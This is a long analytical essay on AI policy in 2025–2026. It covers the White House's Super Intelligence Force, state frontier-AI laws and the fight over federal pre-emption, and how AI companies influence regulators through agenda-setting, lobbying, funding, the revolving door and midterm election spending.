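Five days later Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) notes that Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and has no background in the technology industry. The other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. All four report to the president and his chief of staff. According to Trump's announcement,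 quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the group's task is to keep America in the lead in AI and protect the public.

These two tasks can conflict. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, largely because critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety. The Super Intelligence Force has much less power than the commission had, because it cannot issue binding rules. Its job under its charter is to recommend better ways to respond to AI incidents using powers the government already has, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

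The force adopted its charter on 15 October and has until about mid-February 2027 to recommend how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael will set up a system for companies to warn the government of hacks and other failures, and that, according to a White House account, the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. The leaders had already told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". Without a statute that requires notification, they would have to find an existing law under which to punish delays.

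In an executive order of 2 June 2026, the administration also asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to an advanced model before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

The Federal Trade Commission does have legal powers, although Congress did not write them with AI in mind. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. These powers could give the voluntary accord some legal force. If a company falsely told the public that outside auditors checked its controls, the commission could argue that the company had deceived its customers. But Ferguson would have to be willing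 to bring the case, and he also helps lead a body whose first task is to keep American AI ahead.

### The states, Britain and China

American states have gone further than Congress:

- **California** has required large frontier developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.
- **New York** will impose similar duties from January 2027 and wants incident reports within 72 hours.
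- **Illinois** has a law, in force since January 2026, that makes employers liable if their use of AI discriminates against workers or job applicants.

In practice, California's and New York's laws apply far beyond those two states, because developers release the same models across the country and can hardly write a separate safety plan for each state.

Britain has no statute specific to frontier AI. Regulators of medicine, finance, data protection and other fields apply their existing powers. The AI Security Institute, a government body with its own researchers, tests models that developers agree to share. It can publish its findings but cannot stop a release. Because its access is voluntary, the institute could lose some of it if it criticised the companies too harshly.

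China requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to obey content rules. If a service could sway public opinion, the company must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration leads this work with other ministries. The rules give officials close control over what chatbots say, but do not cover models not offered to the public in China. Because the Communist Party leadership has authority over the ministries and the courts, a company that dislikes a decision has few places to appeal.

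### The fight over federal pre-emption

Most of the American debate over AI rules has been about whether the federal government should override state laws, which Congress can do by statute. In 2025 Republican leaders tried to put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. By November, Republican leaders were looking for another bill to attach the idea to (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), but that attempt also failed.

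Trump then tried to block state AI laws without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 required the attorney general to create a task force whose only job was to challenge those laws in court. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose part of a federal broadband grant. In a January 2026 memo, the Department of Justice set up the task force and instructed it to argue, among other things, that such laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.

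The president cannot repeal a state law by order. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, made this point within days of the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order is addressed to federal officials and does not bind state legislatures, but a lawsuit, a lost grant or a stern letter can still change what a legislature does.

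Utah was the first state to face this pressure. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it passed a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill died in the Senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5 percent of the vote, so the White House's opposition evidently did not destroy his support among Republican voters.

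In Colorado, xAI sued to block the state's 2024 AI Act, which aimed to prevent algorithms from discriminating in areas such as hiring and lending. The Justice Department joined the suit. Among other things, it objected to an exemption for AI that increases diversity, arguing that the exemption allowed unequal treatment without the justification the Constitution requires (Barnes & Thornburg, *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*). The state agreed not to enforce the act against xAI while the court considered a request to block it. On 14 May, before any ruling, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower law to replace the act.

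The lawsuit may have sped up this retreat, but it was not the only cause. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that Polis expressed reservations about the original act on the day he signed it in 2024, because he feared it would hamper innovation.

Minnesota's legislature voted almost unanimously to ban AI tools that turn photographs of real people into sexual images. xAI sued in late July on free-speech grounds, and the Justice Department backed the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On 4 September a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months before suing and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). xAI has appealed. The ruling did not settle whether the ban violates free speech or whether federal AI policy can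 override a state law when Congress has passed no statute on the subject.

On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's would be pre-empted to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no authority to pre-empt state law. A policy statement would also carry less legal weight than a formal regulation, and a court could decline to follow it.

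Proposals in Congress to pre-empt state laws have narrowed with each attempt. A June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have pre-empted them for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze, predicting that technology companies would use the freeze in court to attack state laws.

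In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas: openness about risks, outside audits and incident reports. It would not affect general laws or state protections for children, which helps consumers, but California and New York have concentrated their frontier AI laws in the three restricted areas.

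Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 elections, which weakened the case for pre-emption in Washington. On 19 November Trahan outlined a new version of the bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law would replace weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in force. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Governors of both parties also want to keep a role for the states. On 22 November the National Governors Association asked Congress for a national framework in which the federal government oversees national and international risks and states govern the use of AI in areas they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

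### One national standard or many rule-makers?

The technology industry's first argument for a single standard is the cost of complying with conflicting state laws. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said that some states require websites to check users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. States could also define an AI product differently. Schruers argued that such conflicts hurt small businesses most and could lead some services to leave a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

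His association counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It also estimates that pre-emption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue it expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the association's assumptions. The argument about small businesses is strong for laws on how companies use AI, since a small employer may hire in several states. It is much weaker for laws on frontier developers, because a start-up that trains no frontier models does not have to publish a safety framework.

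Defenders of state laws reply that Congress has not acted, and that states can try different approaches and correct mistakes sooner. Fiefia said in the same debate that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Defenders also draw on the theory of capture. To weaken a single national rule, a company has to win over one legislature or agency. But if four large states each have their own rule, a company that sells one product nationwide has to satisfy the strictest, so weakening the other three would gain it little.

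Suppose a company has a 30 percent chance of shaping a national rule in its favor and a 50 percent chance of doing so in each of four states, because states have fewer experts. If the state outcomes are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all four is only about 6 percent (0.5⁴). But they are unlikely to be independent, since the same companies lobby every state and legislators copy one another's bills. If the states always moved together, the chance would be 50 percent, and the national rule would be safer. White House pressure on several states at once also makes their decisions less independent, so having many rule-makers offers less protection than their number suggests.

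Pre-emption is most worrying when Washington removes state rules and puts little in their place. Carpenter and Moss gave the federal banking agencies that overrode state mortgage laws as an example of corrosive capture. Replacing state laws with a strong federal statute would be less worrying. A federal floor, which states could exceed, would keep much of the benefit of both systems, though someone would have to decide whether a state law was stricter than the federal one. If a state required faster incident reports than the federal law but covered fewer kinds of incident, each side could claim to have the more protective rule.

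### Where the fewest people decide the most

In the United States, the leaders of a few companies make most of the largest decisions about frontier AI: whether to train a more capable model, whether it is safe enough, and who may use it. State laws can force those leaders to publish a safety plan and report failures, and the European Commission can act once a company offers a model in Europe. Under the White House accord, a company chooses its own auditor and board committee, and no outsider can order it to delay a release.

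Within the government, power has become concentrated in the executive branch. Four officials lead the Super Intelligence Force, and two commissioners were enough to approve the trade commission's proposal on state laws. The Justice Department now has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which has absorbed the group that challenges state laws. Federal prosecutors may have to notify this task force before they open an AI investigation or bring charges, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Notification could prevent duplicate or contradictory cases, but it would also give a few political appointees a chance to stop a case.

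Control over chip exports is just as concentrated. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department decided which companies qualified. Congress did not vote on the department's approvals. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 these approvals covered nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

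The new Congress could take back some of this authority when it meets in January, but Democrats will have only 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate. They would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that blocks most bills. If Trump vetoed their bill, they would need eleven Republican senators and about thirty Republican representatives to override the veto. The president and 34 senators can therefore keep the United States without a federal law on frontier AI.

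## How do AI companies influence the people who make the rules?

Few people decide American policy on frontier AI, so a company that wants to change it needs to persuade only those few. Most of this persuasion is legal and much of it is private, so researchers have studied it indirectly, by interviewing people who work near policymakers, classifying news reports and reading public records.

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in early 2024 with AI policy experts, mostly Americans at universities, think tanks and campaign groups. They showed each interviewee a table of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

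| Channel | How it works | Interviews that named it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | Shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Direct lobbying | Meeting officials to argue for or against a policy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | Funding or hiring people whom officials see as independent | 10 |
| Managing information | Releasing helpful facts and withholding awkward ones | 9 |
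| Status | Benefiting from officials' respect for experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Influence over the media | Shaping the coverage that officials and voters see | 7 |

The numbers are based on what these experts noticed, which may differ from what works. The table probably prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues also did not approach anyone at a general-purpose AI developer, so nobody gave those companies' side.

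Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using rules against competitors. Most also thought that American AI policy had not been captured, although they spoke before most of today's state laws existed.

### Setting the agenda

Officials have time to consider only a few proposals, and the first detailed one often becomes the draft that others amend. Safety frameworks are an example. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stronger safeguards as its models reached higher levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised governments that they would each have one. California's law now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework. Before that law existed, one of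 Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that company announcements like these were in effect setting the agenda for regulation.

The public gained something, because the state can now penalise a company for breaking what used to be a voluntary promise. But the law lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable, and legislators writing the law from scratch might have set that limit themselves. Whether this counts as capture depends on what they would have passed otherwise, which nobody can observe.

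Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that safety work can also help companies hold off binding rules. Their main example is evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Companies describe these tests as rigorous when they present their voluntary commitments, but as immature when legislators propose legal duties. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early" when he wrote about SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill.

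The two positions are compatible, because a test may be good enough to persuade a company to delay a release without being reliable enough for a court to impose a fine. But any science can mature further, so a company could argue indefinitely that the science is not mature enough, unless it says what evidence would be enough. Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety measures don't work, and they infer the measures' political function mostly from how companies use them, which does not prove intent.

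In *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, the AI Now Institute makes the harsher accusation that the industry persuaded the US government to follow industry-led expertise on safety, and that much of the industry then fought SB 1047, which the institute considers a narrow bill. This would be strong evidence of bad faith if the same companies had done both for the same reasons, but "the industry" includes developers, investors and cloud providers, and they did not all take the same position.

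Companies can also use slogans to set the agenda. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for 27 mechanisms of capture in 100 news articles and found 249 instances. The most common were attempts to shape public debate and "elusion of law", the researchers' term for ignoring or stretching existing laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and competition. The claim that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape in 15.

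These counts depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 75 from Reuters, published around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. They drew the other 25 at random from articles that team members had shared with one another. Lobbying appeared in ten of the 25 shared articles but only two of the 75 from Reuters. Reporters quote the speeches given at summits, but a private meeting with a minister may never reach the news. The low count for lobbying in the Reuters articles is therefore a poor measure of how common lobbying is.

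The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each article separately, and at first they chose identical mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. For example, one labelled a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and a defence start-up as economic coercion of the government, but the other did not, and they dropped the label. They settled all their disagreements by discussion, and a different pair might have settled them differently.

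Many of the 27 mechanisms are also attempts at influence, which may fail. An executive who says a rule would stifle innovation might be right. Birhane and colleagues call their study descriptive and say it does not measure the extent of capture. The study is more useful as a catalogue of tactics and arguments than as evidence of how often they succeed.

### Direct lobbying

Lobbyists meet officials, suggest wording and explain how a proposal would affect their clients. Companies can afford more of this than most campaign groups can. According to figures that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry had hired 85 percent of them. One interviewee said that industry accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission held that year.

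An imbalance in meetings does not show what the companies asked for or whether they got it. Counts of "industry" meetings can also include businesses with opposing interests, such as a record label that wants strict copyright rules and a developer that wants loose ones. Several interviewees said that trade associations can make companies seem to officials to agree when they don't, and that the largest members may have the most control over what the association says. A company can also support regulation in public while its trade association opposes the details.

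Nvidia lobbied the US government at the highest level over chip exports. In April 2025 the government told the company that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, although Nvidia had designed the chip to comply with earlier limits. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the restriction would hand the Chinese market to its Chinese competitor Huawei. He met President Trump in July, and within days Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences.

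The timing suggests that the lobbying worked, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the chips were part of a trade deal in which China would supply rare-earth magnets. Both explanations could be true, since a president looking for something to trade might pick the concession that a prominent executive had just recommended. Even if Huang changed Trump's mind, it would be capture only if the sales left the public worse off. Some officials thought the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, while others thought the sales would strengthen a military rival.

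### Supplying the information that regulators lack

Regulators that cannot train a frontier model depend on the companies that can. Dickinson observes that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to companies for it, although the companies have a stake in the advice they give.

A company can mislead an official without saying anything false. Suppose a dangerous model has a 50 percent chance of passing any one safety test. A developer runs ten tests and tells the regulator about five that the model passed. If the regulator believes these were the only tests, it will calculate that a dangerous model had about a 3 percent chance of passing them all (0.5⁵). But a dangerous model would pass at least five out of ten about 62 percent of the time, so the results are hardly reassuring. The regulator needs to know how many tests the developer ran.

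OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 is the clearest example of withholding information that Wei and colleagues' interviewees gave. The company's technical report left out the model's size, training data and training method, which developers had often disclosed for earlier models. OpenAI cited competition and safety. Both reasons are plausible, since rivals or people intending harm could copy the method. But European legislators were then negotiating rules for this kind of model, and they had less information about it than they would have had a few years earlier.

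Some information reaches rule-makers in public, since American federal agencies usually invite anyone to comment when they propose a rule or ask for advice. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests concerning AI, leaving out very short comments and mass mailings. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of the same length, universities, government bodies, campaign groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

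The comments showed little sign that companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence. Contrary to expectation, there was also no reliable difference between how much businesses and others cited their own work. Thirty-eight organisations made 55 percent of all self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses.

This is good evidence against one theory of capture, but it covers only part of what companies tell regulators. A developer may cite nothing when it describes an unpublished test of its own model, even though nobody else has that information. Companies also speak through trade associations, which cited laws and court cases at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the evidence changed any rule, because many of the proposals have not led to one.

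Research on other federal rules is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. But they also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a powerful group's comment so that their rejection of it will stand up in court.

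### Funding academics and non-profits

Officials who distrust a company may still trust a professor or a charity, so a company gains if independent people repeat its arguments. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies can look for people who already agree with them and give these people money, advisory posts or publicity. Researchers supported this way may all be sincere, but the support can help them publish more and travel to more hearings than researchers who disagree with the company.

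AI academics also depend on companies for computing power, because few universities can afford to train or study the largest models. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI helped set up the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers for work such as evaluating dangerous capabilities. Yew and Judge argue that such grants can make the companies' preferred approach, voluntary commitments tied to tests, look more legitimate. But the money also pays for work that governments might not have funded, and better tests would help a strict regulator as much as a lenient one. To show that the fund distorts research, someone would need to compare its recipients' topics and conclusions with those of similar researchers who had other funding.

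Sponsoring an academic conference does not guarantee that its papers will agree with the sponsors. Birhane and colleagues list the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency among the academic events that large technology companies sponsor. The conference accepted their paper, which calls the capture of AI regulation an emergency.

Better evidence comes from outside AI. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched corporate charitable grants to comments on American federal rules between 2003 and 2016. Shortly after a company's foundation gave money to a non-profit, the non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' comments did. When recent grantees had commented on the same rule as the company, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was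 closer to the company's comments.

The timing makes it harder to argue that the non-profits had always shared the companies' views, though companies could have spotted groups that were about to take up an issue and funded them just beforehand. Either way, the regulator may be misled, because it sees two apparently independent organisations agreeing and may not know that one recently paid the other. Nobody has yet published a comparable study of AI companies' grants.

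### The revolving door

The revolving door between government and industry tempts officials to go easy on a future employer. Former officials can also sell their contacts and their knowledge of how an office works. People who enter government from industry bring the industry's outlook and perhaps a financial stake.

The strongest evidence concerns contacts. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) studied American lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator left office, the revenue the lobbyist brought in fell by about 24 percent and stayed lower. The lobbyist's expertise in health care or tax had not changed, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection. But the study measures what clients will pay for access, which may be more than the access is worth, and it cannot show that any law changed.

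Several people have left government for the AI industry. Cédric O was France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, then became an adviser to Mistral and one of its shareholders. In 2023 he pushed for the EU's AI Act to regulate companies like Mistral less strictly. Wei and colleagues note that he was previously known as a critic of the technology industry, so his new job may have changed his position. He could also have believed all along that Europe should restrain American giants and help its own start-ups. Either way, his contacts in the French government were valuable to Mistral.

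The most disputed American case is that of David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in early 2025 and kept his position at his investment firm, Craft Ventures. He served as a special government employee, a status that allows people to keep private jobs while working for the government for up to 130 days a year. Federal law forbids officials to take part in decisions that affect their own finances unless they receive a waiver. The White House granted Sacks waivers because it judged his remaining interests too small to affect his work.

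In *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025), The New York Times counted 708 technology investments still held by David Sacks, President Trump's AI and crypto adviser, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Critics said he was shaping policy for an industry in which he was invested. His spokeswoman denied any conflict of interest and said he had followed the ethics rules and lost money by taking the job. He had sold some of his holdings, and the count is a poor guide to the value of those he kept, especially since so many software start-ups describe themselves as AI companies.

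Sacks argued publicly for the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, which gave his office a part in carrying it out. He had favoured light regulation before he joined the government and might have given the same advice if he had owned no shares, so it is hard to prove that his investments influenced the policy. The conflict of interest remains, because the public cannot check which of his motives mattered, and the White House was judging its own adviser when it granted the waivers.

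A government that excluded everyone with industry experience would have trouble hiring people who understand frontier models. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how serious the revolving door was in early 2024. But several expected it to get worse once AI rules took effect, because the officials who wrote the rules would be very useful to companies trying to interpret them.

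### Shared outlook and status

Kwak, who named cultural capture, described three ways it happens. Officials may come to see themselves as part of the same group as the people they regulate, share friends and colleagues with them, or defer to people who seem cleverer or more successful. None of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought regulators identified with AI companies the way Kwak thought some financial regulators had identified with banks, but seven described status as an influence. One said that elected officials want to be seen "with the cool tech CEO". Another described executives who dismiss outside experts as old and out of date and claim that anyone who really builds AI knows there is nothing to fear.

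Senators showed some of this deference at a hearing in May 2023. John Kennedy, a Republican, asked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether he would be qualified to administer new AI rules, which is an unusual question for a senator to ask the chief executive of a company that the rules would cover. Altman said that he loved his current job but would be happy to recommend other people.

A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied all six and found that senators and industry witnesses shared three beliefs: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must stay ahead for the country's sake. Leach thinks senators often dropped the qualifications from witnesses' claims. At the first hearing, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that AI might one day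 help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Industry witnesses were prominent, but senators also heard from critics, former employees, media companies and a state election official. Leach says that witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, but her numbers don't clearly support this. She counts 21 people who testified, yet elsewhere writes that industry representatives were ten of sixteen participants. She also lists Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio as partly in the technology industry, although both are academics who called for strong regulation.

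Her evidence that senators took their ideas from companies is even weaker. She points out that an Nvidia executive said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle" and that Cory Booker, a Democratic senator, used the same image. But Booker used it at the first hearing and the executive at the third, so Booker cannot have learned it from that testimony. The largest claim about benefits, that human-level AI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion, came from Stuart Russell, a university professor who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. People in politics, universities and companies may hold the same beliefs because they read the same newspapers.

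The shared optimism also didn't stop senators from proposing strict rules. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, published a plan for an independent body that would license developers of advanced AI. Congress never enacted it. Attributing that failure to cultural capture would require evidence that deference to executives mattered more than party divisions, lobbying or lack of time.

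### When does expertise become capture?

The best defence of industry influence is that regulators cannot write good rules without it. Vivek Chilukuri, who studies technology and security at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, argues that governments are so far behind on AI that they often don't know which questions to ask (Chalfant, 2026, in *Debatable*). He says rules that ignore what companies know about new capabilities and the reliability of tests would fail or do harm. Nathan Leamer calls it a "dangerous fantasy" to regulate AI while keeping its builders at a distance. Leamer has an obvious interest, because he runs a group affiliated with a pro-AI-industry super PAC, a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections. Chilukuri also thinks that campaign money and the revolving door have damaged the trust that governments and companies need to work together.

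Their point is sound, and the EU's computing threshold for systemic risk illustrates it. In late 2024 developers began to get much better results by letting models compute for longer while answering a question. The threshold is based on training, so it doesn't count this extra computing. Developers knew about the change before legislators did, and a government that refused to talk to them might have kept regulating the wrong quantity for years.

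One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that companies had tried to raise the computing threshold in the European law so that it would cover fewer models. A developer that says a threshold is badly designed may be right, may want to escape the law, or both, and officials cannot tell which by asking the developer.

The Revolving Door Project campaigns against corporate influence on government. Its head, Jeff Hauser, told Chalfant that the government should collect as much information as possible from AI companies, but that they should be "the subjects of regulation, rather than its author." This is a sensible division of work, although who wrote a rule is, on its own, a poor test of whether companies had too much influence over it. Officials may adopt a clause that a company drafted and outsiders examined because it is better than their own. They may also write a bad rule entirely by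 themselves after hearing only what a company wanted them to hear.

Informing a regulator, manipulating it and capturing it can be told apart by what officials could check and what happened to the rule. Suppose a developer tells a regulator that the threshold for inspecting models should be ten times higher. If the developer hands over all its test results, and the regulator shows them to independent experts and agrees, the developer has supplied information, even though the change also saves it money. If the developer shows only the results that favour a higher threshold, it is manipulating the regulator, but this is not yet capture. The regulator might find the missing results, or raise the threshold by an amount that turns out to be harmless. The manipulation becomes capture if it leads the regulator to exempt models that the public needed it to inspect, and if this happens repeatedly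 or in a rule that lasts.

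## Does political money change AI law?

AI companies and their investors also spend money on elections, hoping to influence who writes AI law. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that, ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, they gave over $180 million to super PACs and to groups that need not name their donors. The centre, which campaigns for tighter limits on election spending, argues that corporations tend to get the policies they pay for. The payments are well documented, but their effect on the law is much harder to establish.

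### Who funds what

Two rival networks of super PACs did most of the spending:

| Network | Main backers | What it wants | Raised by September | Spent on the midterms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | Light federal rules in place of state laws | $125 million | At least $54 million |
| Public First | Anthropic; its chief executive, Dario Amodei | Stricter rules, and no federal freeze on state laws without adequate federal safeguards | $80 million | More than $63 million |

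The fundraising totals come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026), and the spending totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Independent researcher Molly White gives a lower figure in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). She counts about $250 million from the cryptocurrency and AI industries together, of which about $170 million came from crypto and roughly $80 million from AI. Her count covers federal races, while the networks' own totals probably include state races and other costs.

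Anthropic supplied half of Public First's $80 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the non-profit that received its money from spending it on elections, and that Amodei gave $1 million himself. The condition may have made little difference, because a group that can fund its other work with one donor's money can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

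Meta concentrates on state politics. It funds super PACs in Texas and California, and it joins Google in backing another that works on California's legislative races, according to WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*. The New York Times reported in February that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races in 2026. Much of this spending doesn't appear in federal totals, because committees that work only on state races generally report to the states.

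Companies spend far less on lobbying, but they do it every year. Meta spent $5.9 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The larger total in that headline is a watchdog group's figure, and Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that in the first half of the year Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly the same as in earlier years, while Anthropic's spending nearly tripled and OpenAI's nearly doubled. These sums cover every subject a company lobbies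 on, including tariffs and copyright, so they overstate what it spends on AI law.

### The contest in New York's 12th district

In October 2025 Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman, entered the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI, and had once worked for the data company Palantir. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner can expect to win the seat.

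Leading the Future made Bores its first major target. An early advertisement said that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation. Public First and other groups that favour regulation supported him. In total, groups spent $8 million against Bores and $19 million for him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, spent another $10 million to help a different candidate, Micah Lasher.

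Lasher won on 23 June. When the Associated Press called the race, he had 39 percent of the vote, Bores had 35 percent and Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, had 10 percent, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026).

Leading the Future's target, Bores, lost, but a single race isn't enough to tell whether its money hurt or helped him. AI groups spent more than twice as much helping Bores as attacking him. His opponent Lasher had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman as well as Bloomberg's money, and Rogelberg notes that Lasher was the favourite. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, thinks the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the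 Future got involved. But Calvin's side would like other candidates to believe this, and Bores would probably have become better known during the campaign anyway, especially with $19 million behind him.

The attack clearly failed to replace a supporter of regulation with an opponent. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech, he told the two AI companies that he would not take his cues from either of them.

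Leading the Future also lost some support because of the contest. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift after many OpenAI employees objected, and Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic donor, said he would not give again. A person familiar with the group's strategy said it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way, according to a news report reposted by Encode AI.

### How the backed candidates fared in November

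Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, 41 of whom had won when NDTV Profit published its count, with two races still undecided. Public First backed 17 candidates, and 10 won.

Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence, because donors often back candidates who will win without them. Suppose a donor supports 40 candidates with a 98 percent chance of winning each and 8 with a 25 percent chance each. The donor should expect about 41 winners (40 × 0.98 + 8 × 0.25 = 41.2) even if its money changes nothing. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found this pattern in the results of Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races.

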